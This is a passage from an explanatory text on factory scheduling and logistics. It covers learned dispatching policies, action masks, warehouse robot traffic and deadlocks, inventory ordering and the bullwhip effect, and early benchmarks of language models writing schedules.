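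For each lot in the queue, the policy used its due dates, waiting time, processing time, set-up time and expected remaining time in the plant. It also used the number of other machines that could do the work and whether one of them was faster. The policy controlled only chosen groups of machines, and the others followed ordinary rules.

Stöckermann and colleagues first looked for the best simple rule in each public model. In Minifab, the best rule was to take the lot with the least processing time remaining. In SMT2020, that rule produced about 37 times as much lateness as the best one, "critical ratio". Critical ratio divides the time left until a lot's due date by the time the lot still needs. So even a hand-written rule can fail badly in a different plant. The Infineon data came with its own rules, which experts had tuned for each group of machines.

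| | Minifab | SMT2020 | Infineon data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Products | 2 or 3 | 10 | Over 100 |
| Rule to beat | Least processing time remaining | Critical ratio, after priority lots and set-ups | Rules tuned by experts |
| PPO | Clear improvement | No clear improvement | No clear improvement |
| Evolution strategies: lateness | Double-digit percentage cut | Double-digit percentage cut | Cut of up to 4% |
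| Evolution strategies: finished wafers | Single-digit percentage gain | Single-digit percentage gain | Gain of up to 1% |

PPO received a reward every hour based on the plant's results over the previous 24 hours, and every choice made within the same hour received the same reward. Each stretch of training data required about 16 decisions in Minifab and more than 3,000 in SMT2020. A lot takes a few days to pass through Minifab and many weeks to pass through the larger plants, so the effects of a choice appear long after its reward. Training on complete episodes made PPO more stable in Minifab, but the larger models produced too much data for the available memory. Stöckermann and colleagues think PPO might do better with more computing power.

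The evolution strategy received one score for each episode of several weeks. For the public models, the score was the lateness of finished lots relative to the reference rule, with at least a tenfold penalty if fewer wafers were finished or the unfinished lots became later. This penalty prevents the problem seen on the simulated paint line, where one learned policy scored well on due dates but left many products unfinished. The same score gave unsatisfactory results on the Infineon data, where output was much harder to maintain, so Stöckermann and colleagues replaced it with one that trades lateness against output more gradually.

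In a plant that runs all year, 1% more output equals about three and a half extra days of production, but the gains come from a simulator, and 4% and 1% are the best results, not averages. Stöckermann and colleagues also trained a policy on two mixes of orders from the Infineon data, with two patterns of machine failure for each, and tested it on other mixes. It kept part of its advantage, but on each measure it did slightly worse than the expert rules in at least one mix. In SMT2020, a policy trained on 50 days of production still beat the reference rule over six months, though by a smaller margin.

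### Why the gain shrinks with realism

The tuned rules on the Infineon data leave less room for improvement than a single textbook rule does. The plant also has more restrictions than SMT2020, which treats all machines in a group as interchangeable. At Infineon, some operations can run on only part of a group, and only certain products can share a batch. Each restriction removes options, and a policy can't improve on a rule when both have only one lot to choose from.

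The real orders also cover more than ten times as many products as SMT2020, in a changing mix, so fewer situations repeat often enough for a policy to learn from them. Finally, the policy controlled only part of the plant, because controlling every machine in the Infineon model needed more computing power than Stöckermann and colleagues had. In all three models, the gains grew with the share of machines the policy controlled, so the 4% may understate what the method could achieve.

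All these conditions changed together, so the study does not show how much each contributed. In another chip-plant study, the measured gain depended on the comparison rule. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues trained dispatching policies in a simulator on 21 real scenarios from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics and tested them on 10 others. The policies with the most training raised throughput by 16% to 21% over first in, first out, but simply taking the lot with the shortest processing time raised it by 14%. The best policy's gain over that simple rule was only about 6%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two overlap. Yeganeh and colleagues did not compare their policies with the plant's own rules, so the gain over current practice is unknown.

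The shortest-processing-time rule did much worse in SMT2020, where it finished 21% fewer wafers than first in, first out. The contrast may come partly from different measures. Yeganeh and colleagues rewarded their policies for completed steps as well as for busy machines, and taking short steps first quickly raises the number completed. They did not include due dates, so a policy could score well while its long jobs became later and later.

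This study also weakens the case against policy gradients, because one of its policies used PPO and gained 16% over first in, first out. Yeganeh and colleagues grouped all the choices made in a six-hour window and matched their combined value to the change in the plant's results over that window, instead of tracing effects from one decision to the next. In an earlier stage of training, a version that followed decisions in sequence did 3% worse than first in, first out, while grouping gave an 18% gain with the same learning method. How credit is shared among decisions may therefore matter more than the choice between PPO and evolution strategies.

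Yeganeh and colleagues also trained policies on a fixed set of recorded decisions, which a plant could do without running an untested policy on its machines. But they couldn't tell from the training error which version of a policy was best. Two versions with the same error raised throughput by 12.6% and 17.1%. A plant that trains a policy from its own records would still need a good simulator or a cautious trial to choose a version.

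### Breakdowns and forbidden actions

A policy must not send a job to a machine that is broken or busy. The usual safeguard is an action mask, a list of the choices that the plant's rules allow at that moment. Before the program calculates the probabilities, it gives every forbidden choice a very large negative score. For example, if the material for C has not arrived, C's score might change from 4 to minus one billion. Its probability then falls to practically zero, and the probabilities of A and B rise to about 98% and 2%.

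Lassoued, Lier and Schwung tested action masking on simulated machines that broke down at random (*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, 2026). Older machines were more likely to fail, and repair times varied. When a machine fails, the mask removes it from the policy's options, and the policy picks the best of the remaining choices without retraining. They also trained a policy without a mask, replacing each forbidden choice with a random permitted one. That policy learned less steadily and ended with worse schedules.

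Each test ran 100 times, with the same breakdowns for the policy and 12 simple rules. The policy's makespan was 3% shorter than the rules' average on small problems and 1.1% shorter on large ones. A plant would use the best rule, not the average one, so those figures overstate the policy's advantage. On the large problems, the policy's lead over the best single rule was 0.7%. With 50 jobs on 15 machines, taking the job with the shortest next operation gave a makespan of 3,575, compared with 3,627 for the policy. The same rule also beat the policy with 100 jobs on 20 machines.

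In these tests, an interrupted operation resumes where it stopped. Real breakdowns can ruin the part in the machine or damage the tool, which would make a bad choice more harmful. Lassoued and colleagues also reported no test with a failure pattern different from the one used in training, so their results show only that a policy can handle familiar disruptions.

### When the plant no longer resembles the training

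Unfamiliar conditions are an example of distribution shift, which also affects the learned models inside a digital twin. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on dispatching in *Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules*. Genetic programming works like a genetic algorithm but evolves formulas instead of schedules. The resulting rule might be as simple as "processing time divided by the job's importance". Zhu and colleagues evolved rules under one set of simulated conditions, tested them under others, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

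The table shows average lateness per job, weighted by importance. Lower is better.

| Test conditions | Rules evolved under the same conditions | Rules evolved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 machines | 639 | 1,003 (evolved with 50 machines) |
| 50 machines | 61 | 1,036 (evolved with 2 machines) |
| Tight due dates | 484 | 772 (evolved with loose due dates) |
| Jobs arriving 30 to 40 at a time | 2,562 | 3,782 (evolved with single arrivals) |
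| 100 jobs | 298 | 280 (evolved with 5,000 jobs) |

The last row is the exception. Adding jobs while keeping the same machines and load produces more decisions of the same kind, so there were more examples to learn the rules from. Changing the number of machines, the due dates or the size of arrivals produces different kinds of decisions.

Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by recording how much work was waiting at a machine each time it chose a job. The distributions of waiting work at 50% and 99% utilisation overlapped by only 9%. Lateness tended to increase as the overlap between training and test decreased, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.91. The distributions for neighbouring loads, such as 75% and 85%, overlapped far more, and rules lost little performance when moved between them.

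A plant could use the same measure as a warning by recording the work waiting at each decision and comparing it with the training data, which requires no new simulation. This check would be particularly useful after the plant raises its load, because longer queues produce choices unlike those in the training data. It would miss changes in other features, such as a new mix of due dates.

### Studies that claim robust transfer

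Several studies are more optimistic. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSched*, trained a policy on problems with 10 jobs and 10 machines and applied it to problems with up to 100 jobs and 20 machines. To help it cope with larger problems, they measured all times relative to the earliest moment at which a job or machine was available, so the numbers do not grow as a schedule gets longer. They also describe the method as working across three types of shop, but they trained a separate policy for each. This shows that the design can be reused, but not that a trained policy can be moved from one plant to another.

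In *DredRL*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also applied policies trained on small problems to much larger ones, with up to 200 jobs on 5 machines. On four sets of public test problems, the policy's schedules were on average 3.8% longer than those of a solver limited to 30 minutes. On some problems with random processing times, the policy beat the solver. Zhao and colleagues leave breakdowns and newly arriving jobs to future work.

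In *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without disturbances on a simulated robot line that assembles gearboxes. They then tested it with randomly varying operation times and with up to 5% of the robots failing. On average, the policy did less than 7.5% worse than policies trained with those disturbances.

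Much of the disagreement comes from what each study changed and what it used for comparison.

| Study | Change between training and test | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Machines, load, due dates, arrivals, type of random variation | Rules evolved for the test conditions | Lateness |
| Xiao and colleagues | Problem size, public test problems | Other learned policies, simple rules, a solver | Makespan |
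| Zhao and colleagues | Problem size, public test problems | Other learned policies, a solver | Makespan |
| Wan and colleagues | Random operation times, robot failures | The same method trained with the disturbances | Makespan and energy |

In the tests by Xiao, Zhao and their colleagues, every job is available at the start. Making such a problem larger does not raise the load as faster arrivals do, and faster arrivals caused much of the drop in performance in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Random operation times are also a mild disturbance, as the tests of a plain right shift suggested.

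Comparing learned policies with each other can hide a weakness they all share. On a standard set of job-shop problems, Xiao and colleagues' policy produced schedules 10% to 23% longer than the best known, while a solver given an hour per problem stayed within 4%. The policy still beat the simple rules in that test, so it could be useful where a decision can't wait for a solver. The choice of policies for comparison also matters. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their policy with the one from *ReSched*, which was published eight months earlier and had come closer to the solver's results on most of the same small problems. On the harder problems with 15 jobs and 10 machines, the gap was 10% for the *ReSched* policy and 31% for theirs.

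A bad rule also affects makespan less than lateness. In the workshop, the worst order takes 18 hours, 38% longer than the best order, which takes 13. If all three jobs are due at hour 13, the best order delivers them all on time, while the worst delivers A one hour late and C five hours late. A policy that looks robust in makespan may therefore still cause many late deliveries.

### One order in a live plant

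Of these seven studies, only the one by Wan and colleagues tested a policy in a working factory, and the test covered one order of five workpieces. The plant makes parts for elevator doors on two identical lines, each with two robots and an assembly machine. The policy learned from the plant's past records without experimenting on the live lines. It assigned the workpieces to the lines and set how the robots moved.

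The order took 132.1 seconds, 26% less than the 178.7 seconds it took with the plant's existing rules. The robots' energy use fell by 43%, according to Wan and colleagues. But the old rules had left one line idle for about a third of the time, so a simple rule that shared the work evenly might have saved some of those seconds too. One run of about two minutes is also weak evidence of how the new rules would perform on the next order or on a day with a breakdown. The figure 178.7 appears as both the old time in seconds and the new energy use in kilojoules, which may be a coincidence but leaves some doubt about the energy result.

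The test took place in the plant that supplied the training records, so it does not show whether a policy would work in another plant. None of the seven studies reports training a policy in one real plant and using it in another. The learned policies for the valve maker and the paint line ran only in simulation.

### Constraints nobody encoded

Wan and colleagues used a step they call projection instead of a mask. Their software moves the policy's raw output to a permitted choice. In their simulations, projection worked better than masking, by a margin that grew with problem size, and they report no rule violations. Both methods depend on a complete and correct list of rules.

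Suppose the two mills in the pump-housing plant share the only fixture that can hold the housings. If nobody has entered the fixture in the model, the mask allows both mills to start housings at once. The policy may favour that choice because it shortened the makespan in every simulated episode. The operator discovers the problem when the second mill is ready and the fixture is still in the first. Part of the policy's measured gain therefore came from schedules that the plant cannot carry out.

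The public chip-plant models show how easily this happens. A mask based on SMT2020 would let any machine in a group take any operation assigned to the group, which Infineon's machines cannot do. The error would come from a normal modelling simplification, not from a mistake in SMT2020.

Even with a complete list of rules, the mask will allow jobs to go to a broken mill if the MES shows it as available. A mask that checks only current conditions can also permit a choice that causes trouble later. In chip plants, some lots must reach their next step within a time limit or repeat the previous one. Unless the mask also checks the queue at the next machine, it may allow such a lot to start when that queue is already too long.

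A mask does not ensure that a permitted choice is good, either. A policy can postpone the same awkward job every day without breaking a rule until the due date passes, and it may make many such choices in unfamiliar conditions. A mask can also leave no valid action. The software from Wan and colleagues stops choosing when this happens, so the plant needs a person or a fallback to take over.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed rules, while real plants change their equipment and face new regulations. A new fixture, a customer's demand for a particular machine or a changed safety procedure can each make the list of rules outdated without causing an error message. Operators are often the first to notice, because they cannot carry out the instruction. If the plant records why they refused it, an engineer can add the missing rule and retrain the policy in a simulator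 that includes it.

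## Moving materials: vehicles, stock and orders

A dispatching rule can only choose among jobs that have already reached the machine. If the next pallet is late, the machine stands idle, and the plant loses as much output as it would in a breakdown of the same length.

The newer mill in the pump-housing example works through a pallet of 40 castings in 47 minutes. If a vehicle brings the next pallet 20 minutes late and no other pallet is waiting, the plant loses about 17 housings. One spare pallet beside the mill would prevent that. A stopped mill also delays vehicles. Pallets fill the space in front of it, so the next vehicle cannot unload. That vehicle waits in the aisle and may block others on their way to other machines.

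Yao and colleagues scheduled machines and vehicles together on their test line, because a late vehicle keeps machines and workers waiting and an early one sits idle. They also point out that travel times are hard to predict because vehicles get in each other's way. A schedule that allows the same time for every trip will therefore be most wrong when the floor is crowded, which is usually when the plant is busiest.

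### Assigning tasks to vehicles

The simplest rule sends the nearest free vehicle to each task. Suppose two vehicles and two pallets are in one long aisle. Vehicle 1 is one minute from pallet A and two minutes from pallet B, which lies in the opposite direction. Vehicle 2 is four minutes from A and seven from B. If Vehicle 1 takes A, Vehicle 2 needs seven minutes to reach B, and the two have to pass each other on the way. If Vehicle 1 takes B, both vehicles reach their pallets within four minutes. Fleet software therefore often matches all free vehicles to waiting tasks at once to minimise total travel time.

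Assigning tasks to minimise travel can crowd robots together. In simulations for *CARVS* (2026), a method for warehouses where robots work beside people, greedy assignment caused congestion near the packing area. Giving idle robots random starting goals spread them out and raised the number of completed tasks by at least 10% on a large map with 100 robots.

Software can also delay choosing which shelf will fill an order. *SOAR* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied warehouses where robots carry whole shelves to workstations and people pick items from them. When an order arrives, the software scores each shelf by the number of ordered items it holds, divided by its distance from the workstation. It keeps the best shelves as candidates and makes the final choice only when a robot picks one up. By then more orders have arrived, and one shelf can often serve several of them. A learned policy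 chooses where each robot goes next.

Tang and colleagues ran this method for seven days in a working warehouse with 198 robots and more than 13,000 orders a day. Each workstation handled 43.4 shelves an hour. A digital twin that received the same orders ran the warehouse's usual rules at the same time and reached 42.0, so the gain was about 3.5%. The twin's figure for the new method was within half a percent of the real one, which supports the comparison. But the usual rules did not run on the real floor that week, so the comparison assumes the twin was equally accurate for them. Geekplus, which makes warehouse robots, employs one of the paper's authors.

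### Finding a path

Path-planning software usually divides the floor into cells and time into steps. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, define two kinds of conflict between vehicles. In a vertex conflict, two vehicles occupy the same cell at the same step. In an edge conflict, two vehicles in neighbouring cells swap places in the same step, which would be a head-on collision on a real floor.

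Prioritised planning avoids both by ranking the vehicles. The first vehicle gets its shortest path. The software then treats the first as a moving obstacle when it plans the second's path, and continues down the ranking. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles, but a bad ranking can send a loaded vehicle on a long detour or leave it without a path. The number of possible rankings grows as fast as the number of possible job sequences at one machine. Since new tasks keep arriving, the software plans a limited number of steps, lets the vehicles carry out the first few and then plans again.

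Zheng and colleagues trained a policy to propose good orders. It tended to give priority to vehicles in congested areas, and in simulation it raised throughput by 25% on average over randomly chosen orders. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* also describes the 25% as a gain over traditional algorithms, a broader claim than the paper's. The article says that the method is still far from use in a real warehouse and that the warehouse-automation company Symbotic funded the research.

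If no ordering of the vehicles gives each one a path, the method of Zheng and colleagues inserts waiting steps until no vehicles conflict. This prevents collisions but does not guarantee that any vehicle will move.

### A deadlock with two vehicles

Two aisle segments, A and B, lie end to end between the store and the mill, and each has room for only one vehicle. Vehicle 1 carries castings through A and then B. Vehicle 2 brings an empty pallet back through B and then A.

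| Time | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Enters A | Enters B |
| 10:01 | Reaches the end of A and needs B | Reaches the end of B and needs A |
| 10:02 onwards | Waits for B to become free | Waits for A to become free |

Two vehicles that each stop to avoid a collision can block each other permanently. No fault alarm sounds because nothing has broken, and the mill they supply stops once it has used up the castings beside it.

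*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) lists the four conditions for a deadlock. All four must hold at once, so removing any one of them prevents a deadlock.

| Condition | In the aisle | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | A segment holds only one vehicle | Build a passing place |
| Holding while waiting | Each vehicle keeps its segment until the next is free | Let a vehicle enter only when both segments are free |
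| No preemption | Nothing can take a segment from a vehicle | Make one vehicle reverse |
| Circular wait | Vehicle 1 waits for Vehicle 2, which waits for Vehicle 1 | Make the aisle one-way and send returning vehicles by another route |

Each remedy has a drawback. Reserving both segments together leaves half the aisle empty while a vehicle drives through the other half. One-way aisles lengthen trips and can still jam. If four vehicles fill a ring of four one-way segments, and each may enter only an empty segment, none can move. Keeping one segment free prevents this. *OpenRing* (2026) notes that computer networks use the same method, keeping one free buffer in each ring. It also explains that a general solution is difficult because deciding whether all vehicles can still reach their goals from a given position is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if every segment has room for two vehicles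 or has only one way in or out. Plants can make traffic control much simpler by choosing a layout that meets this condition.

*Hybrid quantum-classical computation for automatic guided vehicles scheduling* (2023) models a working factory that allows one vehicle in each zone, and treats deadlock as an important problem where space is limited. Many traffic systems allow some deadlocks to occur and then detect them. The system in *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026) records which vehicle is waiting for which, then searches for a circle of vehicles waiting for one another. It also looks for vehicles stuck behind the circle. For example, if Vehicle 3 has stopped at the entrance to A, behind Vehicle 1, it has to back away before Vehicle 1 can reverse, even though it is not part of the circle.

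Detection limits the damage only if the software or a person can then free the vehicles. According to MIT News, congestion or a collision can force a company to shut down a whole warehouse for hours while staff fix the problem by hand.

### Charging

Charging reduces the number of vehicles available. If a plant moves 20 pallets an hour and each trip takes 12 minutes, it has enough work to keep four vehicles constantly busy. Five vehicles would be busy 80% of the time. If each also spends 15% of its time charging, the five have the capacity of only 4.25 vehicles and are busy for 94% of the time they are available. Pallets then queue for vehicles, much as jobs queue for a busy machine.

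Vehicles that start the shift fully charged and do similar work will run low at about the same time, so the software should send some to charge early, preferably while a mill is in a long changeover. A vehicle that runs flat in a one-lane aisle also blocks the aisle.

### Vehicle rules written by language models

In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, Li and Li (2026) had language-model agents rewrite the rules for a simulated factory with three production lines. The rules determine which line gets each product, which transport task comes first, which vehicle takes it and when vehicles charge.

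Each version of the rules runs ten times, with different random events. The software replays the lowest-scoring run and records every queue, vehicle movement, charging stop and delay. A manager agent searches this record for the bottleneck and proposes several changes. Other agents write each change as code, which the simulator tests. A new version replaces the old one only if its average score is higher. The language model works only between simulations, so the vehicles follow fixed code that an engineer could read before using it.

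In the best run, the starting rules scored 62.49 out of 100. The trace showed that vehicles seldom charged until their batteries were empty and often drove long distances without a load. New rules for charging and for preferring nearby tasks raised the score to 70.28. Giving priority to tasks that cleared full buffers further down the lines brought it to 75.98. The rules then favored these tasks too heavily, and the early machines ran short of material. Rebalancing the priorities gave the final score of 78.61.

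The best ordinary rules, a solver and three search methods all scored in the low 60s. The final rules beat one method from each group in all 100 test runs, and kept their lead when machines, conveyors and vehicles failed at random. But none of the competing methods could control charging, and almost half of the improvement came in the step that introduced early charging, so part of the advantage comes from this extra control.

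The trace contributed less than the study's title suggests. Without it, the average final score with the strongest model fell from 77.51 to 76.16, and the ranges of the two sets of runs overlapped. Vehicle efficiency also makes up 30% of the weighted score, so a 16-point gain does not translate directly into more finished products.

Agents have also rewritten path-planning software. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had them adapt a general planner to one simulated warehouse floor with 100 robots. About two thirds of the free cells lay in corridors one robot wide, so a robot that stopped to load blocked every robot behind it. In three of six attempts, the agents independently found this bottleneck and adopted similar remedies. They gave robots leaving a corridor priority over those entering, and penalized assignments to destinations behind an occupied cell.

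Throughput rose by between 22% and 60%, and most of the gain remained with a different layout and a larger fleet. The gain mostly disappeared when 80% of the tasks were outbound instead of half, and two of the six programs then did 6% worse than the original. The changes also needed human review. One program could spend 0.88 seconds on a preliminary search and then run for up to another second, although the limit for each decision was one second.

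Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, used a similar method on a detailed simulation of a warehouse run with equipment from KNAPP, which employs some of the researchers. The new planner completed 58.9% more orders than KNAPP's own. In a second test, 800 robots shared a grid with only 819 free cells. Early versions became deadlocked or ran out of computing time after 54 tasks, while the final version averaged 4,253 tasks, 35% more than the better of two leading competition entries. The search for that planner took 42 hours and cost about $700.

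Eder and colleagues also proved that, under stated assumptions, their warehouse planner avoids collisions and completes every accepted goal in finite time, unless someone withdraws or replaces the goal. That time may still be longer than the 47 minutes before the mill runs out of castings.

### DeepFleet and the size of the gains

DeepFleet is a group of models that Amazon trained on the movements of its warehouse robots. The models share the basic design of language models but predict robot movements rather than text, despite the headline of Durham (2025), *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*. Durham, a manager at Amazon Robotics, says Amazon uses them because simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing power, and because a model that has learned to predict robot traffic might later learn to direct it.

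*DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, compares four model designs by how well they predict the next 60 seconds of robot movement on seven floors left out of training. The best model overall bases its predictions on each robot and its nearest neighbours. Its predicted paths were 8.7 metres from the real ones on average, and its estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. The congestion estimate from a much larger model that treats the floor as an image was off by 187%.

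Amazon announced in June 2025 that DeepFleet would cut its robots' travel time by 10%. Durham wrote in August that the models could already help to assign tasks and route robots, and made "robot deployments" 10% more efficient. Neither source gives a baseline or a method of measurement. Durham's article describes task assignment as a longer-term goal and congestion forecasting as the initial use, so it is unclear what produced the 10%. Even a 10% cut in travel time would raise output by less than 10%. If a robot spends half its working cycle travelling, the cycle becomes only 5% shorter, and output does not rise at all if the people at the workstations are the bottleneck.

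Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026), also from Amazon Robotics, measured a smaller effect more carefully in *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*. When one shelf blocks another, the robots can either shuffle shelves within the storage block, which is slow, or send the blocking shelf elsewhere, which adds traffic to the lanes. A penalty setting determines the choice, and each plan can have the lowest penalty while the plans together cause congestion.

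Tokekar and colleagues had the software vary the setting slightly, in a cycle of about 52 minutes, and move it in whichever direction raised throughput. In simulation, fixed settings tuned for one floor or fleet size gave 5.0% lower throughput on another than this method did. When half of the workstations closed partway through, the adaptive method gained 8.4% over the whole run.

| Source | Gain | Compared with | Evidence |
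|---|---|---|---|
| Eder and colleagues | 58.9% more orders | KNAPP's own planner | Simulation |
| *Late Autumn* | 22–60% throughput | A general planner | Simulation |
| Zheng and colleagues | 25% throughput | Random priorities | Simulation |
| Amazon | 10% travel time | Not stated | Company announcement |
| Tokekar and colleagues | 5.0% throughput | Settings tuned elsewhere | Simulation |
| *SOAR* | 3.5% throughput | The warehouse's usual rules | Seven days on a live floor, old rules in a digital twin |

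The smallest gain, 3.5%, is the only one backed by a live run, though it is still valuable at a site this busy. The studies differ in method and baseline, so the comparison does not prove that the larger gains would shrink in use, but a plant should not budget for a 25% gain based on a simulation alone.

### Replenishment

Vehicles can only fetch castings that the plant has ordered in time. Most ordering software uses an order-up-to level, the quantity that stock on hand and stock on order should reach together after each order:

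order-up-to level = L × m + z × σ × √L

- L is the lead time in weeks, counting the wait until the next ordering day.
- m is the forecast demand per week.
- σ is the standard deviation of weekly demand.
- z sets the level of protection, about 1.65 for a 95% chance of not running out during the lead time.

The formula adds a safety stock to the forecast. Suppose the plant uses an average of 400 castings a week, with a standard deviation of 60, and the lead time is two weeks. The forecast for those two weeks is 800 and the safety stock is 140, so the target level is 940. If the store holds 300 castings and another 260 are on the way, the plant orders 380. If the software has no record of the 260 because somebody ordered them by telephone, the plant orders 640.

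The formula assumes a fixed lead time, but a strike, a storm or a cyberattack on the carrier can delay a delivery even when demand is steady. If the lead time has a standard deviation of half a week, the safety stock needed for the same protection rises from 140 to about 357. A plant with an unreliable supplier may therefore gain more from firmer delivery dates than from a better demand forecast.

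### Why orders vary more than demand

Replenishment software can turn small changes in demand into large swings in orders, an amplification usually called the bullwhip effect.

Suppose the plant forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks and keeps its safety stock constant. Each week it replaces the castings it used in the week before, D(t−1), and adds any change in the order-up-to level. When the newest week enters the average and the oldest drops out, the forecast changes by the difference between the two divided by p. The level changes by L times that. The order is therefore

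q(t) = D(t−1) + (L/p) × [D(t−1) − D(t−p−1)]

or, after collecting terms,

q(t) = (1 + L/p) × D(t−1) − (L/p) × D(t−p−1).

If demand in different weeks is independent, the variances of the two terms add up:

Var(q) / Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The standard deviation of orders is 1.46 times that of demand, so a standard deviation of 60 castings in the plant's demand becomes about 87 at the foundry.

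Suppose demand is 400 every week except for one week of 450. The next order is 1.4 × 450 − 0.4 × 400 = 470, a rise of 70 in response to an increase of 50. Five weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, and the order falls to 380. The foundry receives a surge and then a dip in orders, although the plant's demand rose only once, by 50 castings.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) published this result in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. They give it as a lower bound, because a plant that also recalculates its safety stock from recent forecast errors adds further variation. If the correlation between one week's demand and the next is ρ, the bound becomes 1 + (2L/p + 2L²/p²) × (1 − ρ^p). At ρ = 0.9, the bound in the example falls from 2.12 to 1.46. Their model also lets a company return surplus stock free of charge (a negative order), which few suppliers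 would accept.

The effect grows at each step up the chain. If the foundry and its metal supplier use the same method, with L = 2 and p = 5, the variance of orders relative to customer demand changes as follows.

| Orders placed by | Each company forecasts from the orders it receives | All companies forecast from customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| The foundry | 5.12 | 3.88 |
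| The metal supplier | 13.5 | 6.28 |

Sharing customer demand more than halves the variance at the last step but does not remove it, because every company still updates its forecast. Averaging over ten weeks instead of five lowers the plant's figure to 1.48, and so does halving the lead time, but a longer average reacts more slowly when demand really changes. If demand is stable, it is best to leave the forecast unchanged, since each order then replaces last week's use. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, identified other causes, including large batch orders, price promotions and customers who order extra when they expect a shortage.

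### Learned policies and agents that place orders

Reinforcement learning can replace the order-up-to rule. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (2022), Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues tested it on three standard inventory problems, where it matched the best existing heuristics after a lot of tuning. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon used past data to build a simulator with uncertain delivery times and lost sales. Their policy beat standard inventory formulas in simulation and in real use.

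Learned policies may be most useful when other companies order badly. Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, trained a policy to play one company in a four-stage supply-chain game. Its orders were close to optimal when the other three companies followed order-up-to rules, and it did much better than an order-up-to rule would have when they ordered as people tend to. Warehouse workers and planners also depart from software's packing and ordering advice, so a policy that works well only with rational partners could do badly in practice.

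Language-model agents have a more mixed record. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had them run a simulated vending machine for long periods, ordering stock and setting prices. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Those models date from early 2025, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current ones. Ordinary software can catch these mistakes by keeping the list of outstanding orders itself and blocking any order that would take the total far above the order-up-to level.

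### The fire at Erith

Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses in which robots travel on rails above a grid of stacked crates. On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out in its warehouse at Erith, in south-east London. Ocado said three robots had collided on the grid. The damage affected less than 1% of the grid, but the company estimated that it lost about £35 million in sales.

Three robots can collide because the traffic software sent them to the same place, because one reported the wrong position or because one failed to stop. A proof that a plan contains no collisions addresses only the first cause. A plant therefore also needs independent sensors and brakes, and ways to stop a small fire from closing the whole site.

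Charging is also a fire risk. In February 2019 a fire destroyed Ocado's warehouse at Andover, in southern England. Ocado traced it to an electrical fault in a battery-charging unit, which set fire to a robot's plastic lid.

### Nike's demand planning

In 2000 Nike began using demand-planning software from i2 Technologies. In February 2001 it announced that quarterly sales would be about $100 million lower than expected, and its share price fell by about a fifth. The company had ordered too many slow-selling shoes and too few popular ones.

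In the CIO magazine article *Nike Rebounds*, Koch (2004) traced much of the trouble to how Nike had installed the software. Nike had customised it so heavily that it ran slowly, and it fitted poorly with the company's older systems. The programs for forecasting demand and planning supply stored data in different formats, so staff had to move data between them by hand. i2 blamed the customisation and said Nike should have introduced the software in stages.

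Nike later moved its short- and medium-term planning for shoes into its ERP software, which relied more on actual orders and less on statistical forecasts. Shoes take months to make and ship, so by the time a company sees from its sales that a forecast was wrong, more of the wrong shoes are already on their way. Nike could have run the old and new planning methods side by side for a season, with planners comparing the two sets of orders before sending either to a factory.

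## Language models and agents as production planners

The agents that rewrote vehicle rules for a simulated factory worked between simulations, so an engineer could read the new code before any vehicle followed it. A language model can also take part in planning while the plant is running. Suppose the workshop's shift starts at 06:00, the cutter fails at 10:00 and the planner types "Cutter down until two, what do we do with job B?" The software could use a language model in three ways:

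- The model writes the new schedule itself, with a start time for every operation.
- The model turns the message into a formal problem, and a solver computes the schedule.
- The model works as an agent. It looks up orders and stock in the plant's software, runs simulations and proposes a plan, perhaps with the help of other agents.

The planner may see the same chat window in all three cases, but the mistakes to watch for are different.

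### Writing the schedule directly

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 language models on 1,132 scheduling problems in plain English. The problems came from established research collections with known good solutions, and templates turned the data into text. The instructions told each model to reply with only a schedule, without using tools or code. A separate program checked every schedule against the original data.

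The table shows how often the schedules were feasible.

| Type of problem | Problems | GPT-5.5 | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 262 | 98.1% | 14.5% |
| Nurse rosters, one week | 80 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Nurse rosters, four weeks | 69 | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Project scheduling, multi-mode | 300 | 56.7% | 17.5% |
| Project scheduling, single-mode | 400 | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| University timetables | 21 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
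| All | 1,132 | 55.9% | 15.2% |

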